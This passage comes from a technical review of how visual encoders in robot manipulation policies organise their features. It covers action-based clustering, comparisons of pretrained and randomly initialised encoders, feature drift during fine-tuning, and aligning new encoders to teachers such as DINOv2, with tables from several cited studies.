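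When the team instead used a clustering algorithm to sort the raw actions into five classes, CDNV rose during training and was considerably higher than for the goal-based classes. The encoder seems to have grouped images more by where the block had to go than by the exact movement that came next. A pretrained encoder might also represent the relation between an object and its target.

Falling scores don't necessarily mean that separate clusters formed. An encoder that outputs $(x,y,\theta)$, with each number spread evenly between −1 and 1, would have no gaps between classes, yet its STDNorm would be 0 and its CDNV only about 0.17. STDAngle, at about 0.47, is the only measure that would clearly distinguish it from a collapsed encoder. When Qi and colleagues divided the poses more finely, into 64 or 216 classes, the clustering was weaker and CDNV sometimes rose again during training. This would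 fit an encoder that records the pose partly as a continuous quantity.

### Training an encoder to form the groups first

With only 100 demonstrations, the clusters were weaker. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet for 50 passes through the data to reduce the three collapse measures, then trained the whole policy on actions for another 50. They trained the comparison policy on actions for all 100 passes.

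| Shape of the pushed block | Actions only | Goal-based clustering first | Action-based clustering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.202 | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| O | 0.423 | 0.720 | 0.769 |
| B | 0.385 | 0.504 | 0.488 |
| T | 0.241 | 0.347 | 0.351 |

*Average share of the target that the block covered, from Qi and colleagues. The O had a piece missing, to make its rotation visible.*

The gains were smaller with DINOv2, ranging from zero on the B to about 0.09 on the O. On a real robot with 100 demonstrations, the ResNet policy succeeded in eight of ten trials with clustering and five of ten without. With 200 demonstrations and a cluttered table, it succeeded in nine trials with clustering and six without. The clustering stage used the block's true pose, which the comparison policy never received, so some of the benefit may come from the extra labels.

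A navigation study suggests that the arrangement of the groups matters too. In *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, Son, Kim and Seo (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach a place shown in a photograph, and sorted images by the direction of the goal, from far right to far left. On a simulated city route with several intersections, the policy trained only on actions succeeded in 48% of trials. Pretraining its encoder towards equally spaced classes, as in push-T, gave 40%, and pretraining it with ordinary classification of the directions gave 16%. Pretraining it to place the directions in order along a line gave 74%. Equal spacing separates "far left" from "slightly left" as much as from "far right", which makes little sense for steering.

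Son and colleagues also examined images that the policies had not trained on. In the policy trained only on actions, the directions appeared in the right order along the line but overlapped heavily. They were much less distinct than the collapse on training images might suggest.

### Different starting weights

The important comparison for convergence is between encoders that started from random weights and encoders that started from pretrained weights. Qi and colleagues observed the clusters in push-T policies with a pretrained DINOv2 encoder and with a ResNet, both trained end-to-end, but they don't state which weights the ResNet started from. The clusters also formed in a version of the task with a cluttered background, where the ResNet started from ImageNet weights.

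They compared the two starting points only by score. On the plain background, policies scored 62.8% when they started from ImageNet weights and 63.7% when they started from random weights. On the cluttered background, they scored 56.1% and 46.7%, respectively. Frozen encoders scored between 30% and 33% in every case, whether their weights came from ImageNet or were random. Nobody appears to have published collapse measures or CKA for such a pair of policies.

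Qi and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet features are first grouped by categories such as dogs and cats, then regroup around the robot's goals. To test this, they trained one policy on five pushing tasks, one after another, changing the object's colour and shape and adding distractors. Clusters formed for each new task, while those for the previous task weakened or stopped improving. This shows that features regroup between pushing tasks, but not that they regroup from ImageNet categories to robot goals.

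Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *CLASS*. They trained diffusion policies by behaviour cloning, starting from random, ImageNet and R3M weights, all with a ResNet-18 and a spatial softmax. They then ran the robot without the action head. At each step, the robot found the demonstration frames with features most similar to its current ones and followed a weighted average of their actions. This works well only if frames with similar features call for similar actions.

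| Task | ImageNet, no robot training | R3M, no robot training | Cloned from scratch | Cloned from ImageNet | Cloned from R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Pass a cube between two arms | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Push-T | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

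*Success rates when the robot copies actions from similar frames, with a fixed camera and fixed colours, from Lee and colleagues.*

Behaviour cloning raised the success rate of every pretrained encoder, which suggests that it moved images with similar actions closer together. Policies started from random and R3M weights finished within three points of each other on four of the five tasks. On push-T, R3M rose from 0.00 to 0.65, close to the 0.62 of the encoder trained from scratch. These similar results are some of the best evidence that training on actions leads the two kinds of encoder to group images in more similar ways. The evidence is indirect, because two encoders can each retrieve suitable actions from different frames. The starting weights also still mattered, since ImageNet weights kept a clear advantage on the nut and block tasks.

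The untrained columns probably understate what R3M and ImageNet features contain, because the networks had a new spatial softmax and different normalisation layers from those used in pretraining. The search for similar frames also used proprioception, which may explain why LIBERO-Object was easy for every encoder.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) maps how one larger policy arranges quantities like the gripper's opening and the target's position, and finds the same shapes in two other models. Vision-language-action models build on pretrained networks, however, so the similarity could come partly from pretraining.

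### Same-action neighbours in a jumping game

Arnold and Sha (2023) directly measured how well an encoder's features group images by action in a reinforcement-learning experiment, reported in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*. For each image, they found the five images with the nearest features and counted how many had the same best action. The average share, called purity, was 98.75% for a fine-tuned encoder, 91.41% for a frozen one and 82.98% for one with random weights.

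The task was extremely simple. A block crosses the screen and has to jump over an obstacle, and its only actions are "move right" and "jump". The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle and to move right otherwise. Most images therefore share one action, which makes high purity easy to reach. If nine in ten images called for moving right, two images picked at random would agree in

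$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of cases, about the score of the random encoder.

The frozen encoder here was also trained more narrowly than R3M or DINOv2, by reinforcement learning on versions of the same game with the obstacle in other places. A linear probe could predict the best action from its frozen features with 100% accuracy, yet a policy built on them did worse than one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning evidently made information already present in the features easier to use. Images with the agent 14 and 15 pixels from the obstacle look almost the same but require different actions, so features arranged by appearance put them close together. Arnold and Sha did not report purity for the encoder trained from scratch.

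### Demonstrations that look different

Grouping by action largely failed when Lee and colleagues varied the viewpoint. In the square-nut task, they placed the camera at a random position at the start of each demonstration and moved it during the recording. Copying actions from similar frames then succeeded in 6% of trials with the encoder trained from scratch, 9% with the one that started from ImageNet and 4% with the one that started from R3M.

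The team plotted the features of 20 of these demonstrations with t-SNE. With behaviour cloning from scratch, the demonstrations followed separate paths with little overlap, although they all showed the same task. In a cloned policy that started from ImageNet weights, an image's nearest neighbours mostly shared its viewpoint. Training to reduce action error doesn't prevent these groupings, because a network can reduce the error by learning a separate rule for each demonstration.

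The plot for training from scratch shows an encoder whose policy succeeded in only 6% of trials, even with its action head, compared with 85% when the camera was fixed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the push-T clusters, which formed in images from one viewpoint. It suggests that behaviour cloning groups images by action mainly when the demonstrations already look alike.

CLASS, the team's own method, first trains the encoder to give similar features to images that precede similar sequences of actions. With CLASS, the demonstrations overlapped in the plot, and the policy succeeded in 68% of trials with the moving camera. The encoder started from ImageNet weights. Success fell substantially without them, even though the new loss favored the same grouping in both cases.

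Pretrained features also tend to group images by appearance. In *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), images of a robot opening a microwave or cabinet door formed four clusters according to the kitchen's layout, such as whether a stove stood in front of the robot. Images from the same stage of the task did not line up across the clusters. Adding a loss based on the robot's state aligned them while preserving the grouping by scene content, so an encoder can organise images by scene and by task stage at once.

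### The learning objective also affects the groups

Two encoders trained from scratch on the same task can still group images differently. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find the goal in a maze using pictures of the maze. They trained one with DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both solved the maze.

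PPO gave similar features to positions with the same best move. DQN gave similar features to positions that were equivalent by symmetry, such as matching junctions on mirrored branches, even where the best moves differed. The two groupings overlapped little, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best move were also equivalent by symmetry.

DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from its current behaviour, which could have caused the difference. Halvagal and colleagues therefore tested SARSA, which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. Its features followed the maze's symmetry, as DQN's did, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference. The contrast was less clear in other tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart, both DQN and PPO grouped images by action, and in the video game Pong, DQN's features favoured symmetry only slightly.

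Behaviour cloning is closer to PPO because it trains the choice of action directly, but the study didn't include it. Still, the objective, like the pooling layer, can change what an encoder trained from scratch learns.

### Two objects, one motion

Grouping images by action can remove differences that pretrained encoders keep. Suppose a robot has to lift a mug or a tin from the left or right side of a table, and the demonstrator uses the same movement for both objects on a given side. An idealised encoder trained on these actions needs only one number, to represent the side, while a pretrained encoder might also represent which object it is, and more strongly than the side.

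| Image | Trained on actions | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left | −1 | (−1, −3) |
| Tin on the left | −1 | (−1, 3) |
| Mug on the right | 1 | (1, −3) |
| Tin on the right | 1 | (1, 3) |

In the encoder trained on actions, the mug on the left and the tin on the left have identical features. In the pretrained encoder, each image's nearest neighbour shows the same object on the other side. Same-action purity, counting one neighbour per image, is therefore 100% for the first encoder and 0% for the second. The CKA between the two encoders is only 0.11, as in the earlier example with the red and blue backgrounds, although both encode the side perfectly. If the next task is to put mugs on a shelf and tins in a bin, a new action head can learn it from the pretrained features but not from the action-trained ones.

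Networks that predict continuous actions can show a version of this loss. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied the features $h$ just before a final linear layer, which computes the action as

$$\hat a=Wh+b .$$

If the action has $n$ numbers, $W$ has $n$ rows, and any part of $h$ at right angles to all of those rows has no effect on the action. In the experiments, that part almost vanished during training. A ResNet-18 that learned speed and steering from 600,000 simulated driving images produced features that varied in essentially two directions. This required weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, though a small amount was enough.

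Such compression can also harm the original task. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) found that collapsed networks made larger errors on new data in five simulated locomotion tasks. These networks' features typically had fewer degrees of freedom than the actions they had to predict.

In most manipulation policies, several layers of the action head separate the encoder from the final linear layer, so the encoder's output may contain much more information than that layer's input. Real demonstrations also rarely use identical motions for a mug and a tin, because a handle or a different width changes the grasp. And networks can retain information that a task doesn't need, since Hermann and Lampinen found that training only partly suppressed such attributes. But the action error doesn't reward an encoder for distinguishing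 the two objects when the demonstrated motions are the same, whereas R3M's language loss does whenever its video descriptions name different objects.

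## Fine-tuning pretrained encoders and aligning new ones to them

If training on robot actions led every encoder to the same features, fine-tuning would move pretrained encoders towards the features that policies learn from scratch. Aligning an encoder trained from scratch with pretrained features would help little, because it would learn those features anyway. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly to build better robots, and some measured how the features changed.

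### Five ways to start an encoder

Chen and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of starting weights, using CoRP, a compact policy with 48.9 million weights. Its encoder turns each camera image into a grid of tokens, which an attention layer called a resampler condenses to 48 tokens per camera. A small action head computes the next 12 actions from these tokens, the written instruction and the robot's state. The team changed only the encoder, using a ResNet-34 and a small vision transformer, each with about 22 million weights and started from either random or pretrained weights. They trained each policy on 40 LIBERO tasks together and tested it 50 times on each task.

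| Encoder | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, DINOv2 weights, fine-tuned | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 weights, frozen | | | | | 77.2 | 0.24 |
| Transformer, random weights | 84.4 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 78.1 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 98.8 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 0.73 |
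| ResNet-34, random weights | 91.2 | 97.8 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 82.1 | 0.54 |

*Success rates in percent on four LIBERO suites, and the score of an action probe, from Chen and colleagues. They give only the average for the frozen encoder.*

For the last column, they froze each trained encoder and its resampler and trained a small probe to predict the next 12 actions from the visual tokens. The score is

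$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2}{\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action sequence, $\hat a$ the prediction and $\bar a$ the average sequence. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The frozen DINOv2 encoder and the transformer trained from scratch succeeded about equally often, with a difference of 0.9 points that is within chance for 2,000 trials each. However, the actions were much easier to predict from the tokens of the encoder trained from scratch, which had a probe score of 0.59 compared with 0.24 for frozen DINOv2. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's score to 0.81 and, in t-SNE plots, brought images from the same stage of a task closer together. These are large changes in the direction that would be expected from training on actions. But the fine-tuned DINOv2 and the transformer trained from scratch still ended up with clearly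 different probe scores and success rates, even though they had the same architecture, demonstrations and losses.

The training losses suggest that longer training would not have helped the random transformer much. The fine-tuned DINOv2 policy had the highest training loss of the four policies with trainable encoders. The policies that started from random weights reproduced the demonstrations more closely but did worse when they controlled the robot. Their action error was already so low that further training on the same demonstrations would have had little left to correct.

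The probe reads the resampler's output, and each policy has its own trained resampler, so the score of 0.24 does not measure everything that DINOv2's patch tokens contain. The team also trained the policies on all the demonstrations, including the one-fifth later used to test the probe. An encoder with trainable weights, unlike a frozen one, could have partly memorised the actions in those demonstrations. Some of the gap between 0.24 and 0.81 may therefore come from memorisation, in which case the gap would shrink on new recordings.

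Almost all of the apparent harm from pretraining the ResNets is in one suite, LIBERO-Goal. Without that suite, the ImageNet ResNet averages 87.0% and the randomly initialized one 85.2%. The ten Goal tasks share a single scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. Performance there depends heavily on how the policy combines the instruction with the image. When the team removed the resampler and passed on all 256 patch tokens, even the policy with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder fell from 95.8% to 55.8% on Goal.

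A small classifier could name the task from the ImageNet policy's visual tokens with 100% accuracy, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy could identify the task but lacked fine visual detail. However, the classifier reads those tokens after they have mixed with the instruction, so it could have learned the task from the words. The ImageNet encoder also had a better probe score than the random one, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply lacked useful detail. Chance in the trials can't explain the 7.6-point gap between the ResNets, but chance in training might explain some of it, because every policy in the table comes from one training seed (42).

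### What changes when five encoders learn the same tasks

Fine-tuning could make pretrained encoders' features more similar to each other without making them match those of an encoder trained from scratch. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report several relevant measurements in *HIVE-Bench*. They tested 20 pretrained encoders with the same type of action head and fine-tuned five of them. They trained a separate policy for each of 12 humanoid kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, and a single policy for 12 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0.

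| Encoder | RoboCasa, frozen | RoboCasa, fine-tuned | RoboTwin, frozen | RoboTwin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 43.2 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DINOv3 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 30.4 | 48.6 |
| VC-1 | 32.6 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 44.0 |

*Success rates in percent, from Liang and colleagues. VGGT-Ω learned to reconstruct 3D scenes from several views; SigLIP2 learned to match images with text.*

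Fine-tuning helped in all ten comparisons. On RoboTwin, the scores of DINOv2, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and VC-1 started up to 24 points apart and finished within eight. This is consistent with the encoders becoming more alike, but VGGT-Ω pulled far ahead of them, and on RoboCasa the same four ended further apart than they began. The ranking of the five encoders on RoboTwin was also the same before and after. Training on actions for 100,000 steps did not erase whatever advantages the encoders had from pretraining. However, their learning rate was a tenth of the action head's, which would tend to keep them close to their pretrained weights.

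DINOv2 gained only two points in each set of tasks, compared with almost 20 in CoRP. The action heads probably account for part of this difference. CoRP's head has 12.2 million weights and was trained on 50 demonstrations per task, while the heads in *HIVE-Bench* have at least 138 million weights and were trained on 500 or 1,000. A large head with plenty of data can adapt frozen features, so how much an encoder needs to change depends on the head and its training data.

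Liang and colleagues then trained three kinds of probe on the RoboTwin encoders before and after fine-tuning. The state probe predicts the robot's joint positions $s_t$ from one frame. The motion probe receives two frames, 16 steps apart, and predicts

$$a_{t+15}-s_t,$$

the difference between the joint positions commanded near the end of that interval and the robot's position at its start. The object probe predicts the 3D position of a bottle, hammer or block, alarm clock or laptop from the first frame of a recording.

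The errors of the state and motion probes fell for all five encoders, but the error of the object probe rose for four of them. The policies became better at moving objects while the objects' positions became harder to read from their encoders. This suggests that training on actions often doesn't strengthen object features, and it is some of the most direct evidence on that question.

The drops in the two probes' errors are less independent than they seem, because the motion target includes the robot's current state. Across the frozen encoders, the two errors had a correlation of about 0.8. The policy here also receives no joint readings, so it would hardly be surprising if it learned to extract the robot's pose from the image.

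The object result also calls for caution. The probe uses only the head camera, while the policy also sees through a camera on each wrist. An encoder may not need to locate the object as exactly from above if the wrist cameras show it well once the gripper is near. The probe also covers only four of the 12 tasks. Finally, a small transformer has to extract the position, so a larger error could mean that the position is encoded in a form that is harder to extract, rather than lost.

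The object features that the encoders had before fine-tuning may still have mattered. Encoders with smaller object errors before fine-tuning tended to have higher success rates afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between error and success. When the errors were measured after fine-tuning, the correlation was positive, at 0.60. Neither correlation is reliable with only five encoders.

One measurement does show the encoders growing more alike. For each image, the team calculated how widely the patch tokens spread over different directions. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the tokens along direction $k$, the participation ratio is

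$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

It equals 6 if six directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it approaches 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. The five encoders had values from 3.15 to 23.62 when frozen and from 5.67 to 7.04 after fine-tuning. The value fell for three encoders and rose for two.

Other statistics changed in the same direction across encoders, though not necessarily to the same value. In all five encoders, the patches within an image became less similar to each other on average. In the four where the comparison was possible, the features varied more smoothly across the image. Training on the same robot tasks gives different encoders some common properties.

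These properties are very general, though. Two encoders can each spread their patch tokens over six directions, with one using them mainly to represent the gripper and the other the table. Their participation ratios would be the same, but an action head trained on one encoder would not work with the other. Liang and colleagues also started every encoder from pretrained weights, so an encoder trained from scratch may or may not fall within the common range.

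### How far fine-tuned features drift

Other researchers have compared a policy's features directly with those it had before fine-tuning. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RARA*, trained a diffusion policy on about 2,000 simulated demonstrations of various skills, then fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of a new task. The policy used ResNet-18 encoders with a spatial softmax. On images from the old tasks, they measured the CKA between the old and new features and tested how well a linear probe could predict an object's position. On images from the new task, they measured the average relative shift

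$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\lVert f_{\text{new}}(I)-f_{\text{old}}(I)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\text{old}}(I)\rVert}\right],$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the encoders before and after fine-tuning.

| Training on the new task | CKA with old features | Object position R² | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
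| Fine-tuning on new and old demonstrations | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.62 |
| RARA | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.23 / 0.31 |

*Averages over five pretraining seeds for moving a pill bottle / placing a container, from Kang and colleagues. The shifts are for scenes like those in the demonstrations.*

Plain fine-tuning made object positions somewhat harder to read, as it did for most encoders in *HIVE-Bench*. Kang and colleagues' probe used objects from the old tasks, which the policy no longer needed. When they kept some of the old demonstrations in the training data, the positions stayed as readable as before, so narrow data seems to have caused the loss. That explanation does not apply to *HIVE-Bench*, where the probe used the tasks the policies had trained on.

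The third row of the table has both the highest CKA of the fine-tuned policies and the largest shift. That looks contradictory, but the two measures use different images and also ignore different things. Suppose an encoder changes its output for a mug from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$, and swaps the coordinates in the same way for every other image. The CKA is still 1, but the relative shift for this image is

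$$\frac{\sqrt{(4-3)^2+(3-4)^2}}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}\approx 0.28 .$$

Multiplying all the features by 1.5 would give a shift of 0.5 but leave CKA at 1. So a shift of 0.5 can mean anything from a harmless change of scale to a thorough reorganisation of the features.

RARA, the team's own method, limits the drift. It first trains the encoder on images from the new task, so that their features resemble those the old policy gave to images followed by similar actions. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes in the features of the old images. Averaged over four RoboTwin tasks, the policy succeeded in 76.0% of trials in familiar scenes and 58.3% in altered ones, compared with 67.4% and 47.3% for plain fine-tuning. On the two tasks in the table, its features moved about half to two-thirds as far as they did with plain fine-tuning.

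Even with the penalty alone, success rose to 73.0% in familiar scenes, but it did not improve in altered ones. Much of the encoder's movement in ordinary fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary for the task, since holding the encoder back should have lowered success if it had been moving steadily towards the features the task requires. Drift is therefore a poor measure of whether an encoder is approaching a common set of features, because two encoders could move equally far in opposite directions.

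Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, found different patterns of drift in two large vision-language-action models. One was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the other was OpenVLA, an open-source model. They compared each model's original image-and-text network with the version trained on robot data and the version fine-tuned on LIBERO. For each pair of versions, they calculated the CKA between matching layers and averaged it over layers:

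$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\mathrm{CKA}\big(H_{a,l},H_{b,l}\big),$$

where $H_{a,l}$ and $H_{b,l}$ contain the features of layer $l$ in versions $a$ and $b$. They did this separately for the positions that hold the image, for those that hold the text, and for both together.

Training on robot data changed the text features most in π0.5, but the image and combined features most in OpenVLA, whose text features stayed closer to the original. The image features come from layers after the visual encoder, where image and text mix, so the result describes the whole policy better than its encoder. The models also differ in that π0.5 lets image and text positions attend to each other in both directions, while OpenVLA lets positions attend only to earlier ones. Shi and colleagues did not compare the scores with those for shuffled images or random features.

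The two models also seem to rely on different parts of the image, although both learned LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. π0.5 seems to rely most on the target object, and OpenVLA on the robot's arm. When the researchers painted over the object with background colour, π0.5's success rate fell by an average of 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Painting over the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 69 points.

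### Why a shared checkpoint makes policies look alike

Two policies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can have a high CKA simply because neither has changed much, so a high score alone doesn't show that they converged.

A single feature is enough to show this. Let $P$ be its value in the original encoder, with variance 1 across images. One policy changes it to $X=P+A$ and another to $Y=P+B$. Suppose that the changes $A$ and $B$ both have variance $v$ and are uncorrelated with $P$ and with each other, so that the policies have learned nothing in common. For a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation:

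$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\left(\frac{\mathrm{cov}(P+A,\,P+B)}{1+v}\right)^2=\frac{1}{(1+v)^2}.$$

With $v=0.25$, the similarity score is 0.64 between the two policies and 0.8 between each policy and the original encoder. All of that similarity comes from $P$. As fine-tuning continues and $v$ grows, the score between the policies falls, although both may be getting better at the task.

Shuffling the images, the usual test for chance similarity, would not reveal that two policies inherited a feature from the same encoder. The inherited feature responds to the same images in both policies, so shuffling would lower the similarity score and make the similarity look learned. Probes and saliency maps have the same limitation. Two policies built on DINOv2 might both separate a mug from the table because DINOv2 already did.

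A convincing test would start the encoders from unrelated weights and track the CKA between them during training. If learning the task makes them more alike, the CKA should rise. Two of the transformers in CoRP would suit this test well, because they differed only in that one started from DINOv2 weights and the other from random weights. Chen and colleagues report no similarity score between them.

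### Training a new encoder to match a teacher

Alignment works in the other direction. The encoder starts from random weights and learns from robot actions as usual, but a second loss pulls its patch tokens towards those of a pretrained teacher such as DINOv2. A typical form is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big(1-\cos\big(q(z_p),\,t_p\big)\Big),$$

where $z_p$ is the policy's token for patch $p$, $t_p$ is the frozen teacher's token for the same patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. The projector $q$ is a small trainable layer that converts the policy's tokens to the teacher's format, since the two may have different lengths. After training, the engineers discard the teacher and the projector, so the finished policy costs no more to run.

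The second loss gives the encoder far more target values to learn from. A small DINOv2 transformer outputs 256 patch tokens of 384 numbers for each image, or 98,304 values, while a sequence of 12 actions for a single arm with a gripper contains 84 values. The teacher's targets also train the encoder directly rather than through an untrained action head.

A low alignment loss shows that the projector can compute the teacher's tokens from the policy's, but the two encoders can still differ. The policy's tokens may contain other information, or may hold the teacher's information in a weak form that the projector amplifies. Because cosine similarity ignores magnitude, the policy's encoder also doesn't have to reproduce the relative magnitudes of the teacher's tokens.

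Bernardy and colleagues tested alignment on diffusion policies with a small vision transformer. After 100 passes through the data, the policy trained from scratch succeeded in 10% of trials on LIBERO-Object, while the one aligned with DINOv2 succeeded in 75%. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot must pick up the same bowl from different places, alignment raised success from 20% to 35%. The gains suggest that, at this point in training, the encoder trained without alignment had not learned everything useful that it could learn from DINOv2.

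Success on LIBERO-Object rose more than sevenfold, although alignment only moderately improved object matching in the nearest-patch test. Perhaps a small improvement in the right features is enough, or the policy may have benefited from something in DINOv2 that this test doesn't measure, such as more precise positions.

Point-MAE, another of their teachers, led to clearer grouping by object category. This network learns 3D shape by restoring hidden parts of point clouds and never learned from photographs, so an encoder can acquire a grouping by category from a source very different from DINOv2's training images. Groupings that look alike in a plot could still depend on different features, perhaps more on surface appearance for DINOv2 and more on geometry for Point-MAE.

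### Missing features or slow ones

The success rates after 100 passes describe only one point in training. With more training, an unaligned encoder might learn the same features, or it might learn different ones. A faster start with alignment is consistent with either outcome.

Results from other policies suggest that encoders trained from scratch can eventually manage these tasks. CoRP's randomly initialized transformer, which also has DINOv2's design without its weights, reached 95.6% on LIBERO-Object and 84.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. It learned 40 tasks together, with written instructions and a different action head, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Bernardy and colleagues. Still, action training without a teacher can produce features good enough for moving groceries into a basket.

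A policy can perform well without learning the teacher's features. Bernardy and colleagues' policy with extra robot training scored 85% on LIBERO-Object, higher than the policy aligned with DINOv2. Yet the patches of the policy with extra training matched objects even less well than those of the policy trained from scratch. This suggests that aligning with a teacher is a faster way to reach good performance, but that ordinary training can also get there.

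Slow learning is a less likely explanation for the gap on LIBERO-Long, whose tasks usually have two steps, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. The randomly initialized transformer in CoRP succeeded in 46.4% of trials, compared with 94.4% for the fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder. But the policy with the random transformer had already fitted the demonstrations more closely than its pretrained counterpart, so the remaining action error provided little training signal for any features it might have lacked. Shortcuts that fit 50 recordings often fail on 500, so more varied demonstrations might have provided a stronger signal.

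Comparing both policies through the end of training could distinguish the possibilities. If the unaligned encoder catches up and its tokens come to predict the teacher's, the teacher's features were only slow to form. If it catches up without resembling the teacher, those features were unnecessary. If its success levels off lower, it probably lacks something useful, which a probe could look for. Aligning another encoder with a teacher that has random weights would show how much of the benefit comes from just having a dense target.

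Kang and colleagues tested alignment on policies that had already learned from many robot demonstrations. One of their comparison methods, BlindVLA, fine-tunes a policy while pulling its visual features towards those of a frozen pretrained encoder. In the RoboTwin experiments, which used DINOv2 as that encoder, BlindVLA had almost the same average success rate as plain fine-tuning, with 67.9% compared with 67.4% in familiar scenes and 47.2% compared with 47.3% in altered ones.

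The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. In familiar scenes, alignment raised success at moving a pill bottle from 32.9% to 47.6% and lowered success at placing a container from 82.0% to 69.3%. The averages alone would fit convergence, because a policy that has seen 2,000 demonstrations might already have learned whatever DINOv2 could add. But if its features had already matched DINOv2's, the extra loss should have had little effect on either task. It seems more likely that the encoder was still quite different, and that moving it towards DINOv2 added something useful for the bottle and disturbed something useful for the container.

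The choice of target also mattered when the teacher was the robot policy itself. In its first stage, RARA matches each new image to old images that preceded similar actions. When those pairs were chosen at random instead, the full method succeeded in only 65.3% of trials in familiar scenes and 40.6% in altered ones, both lower than plain fine-tuning. The random pairs used the same pretrained features, so a pretrained target alone was not enough to improve on plain fine-tuning.
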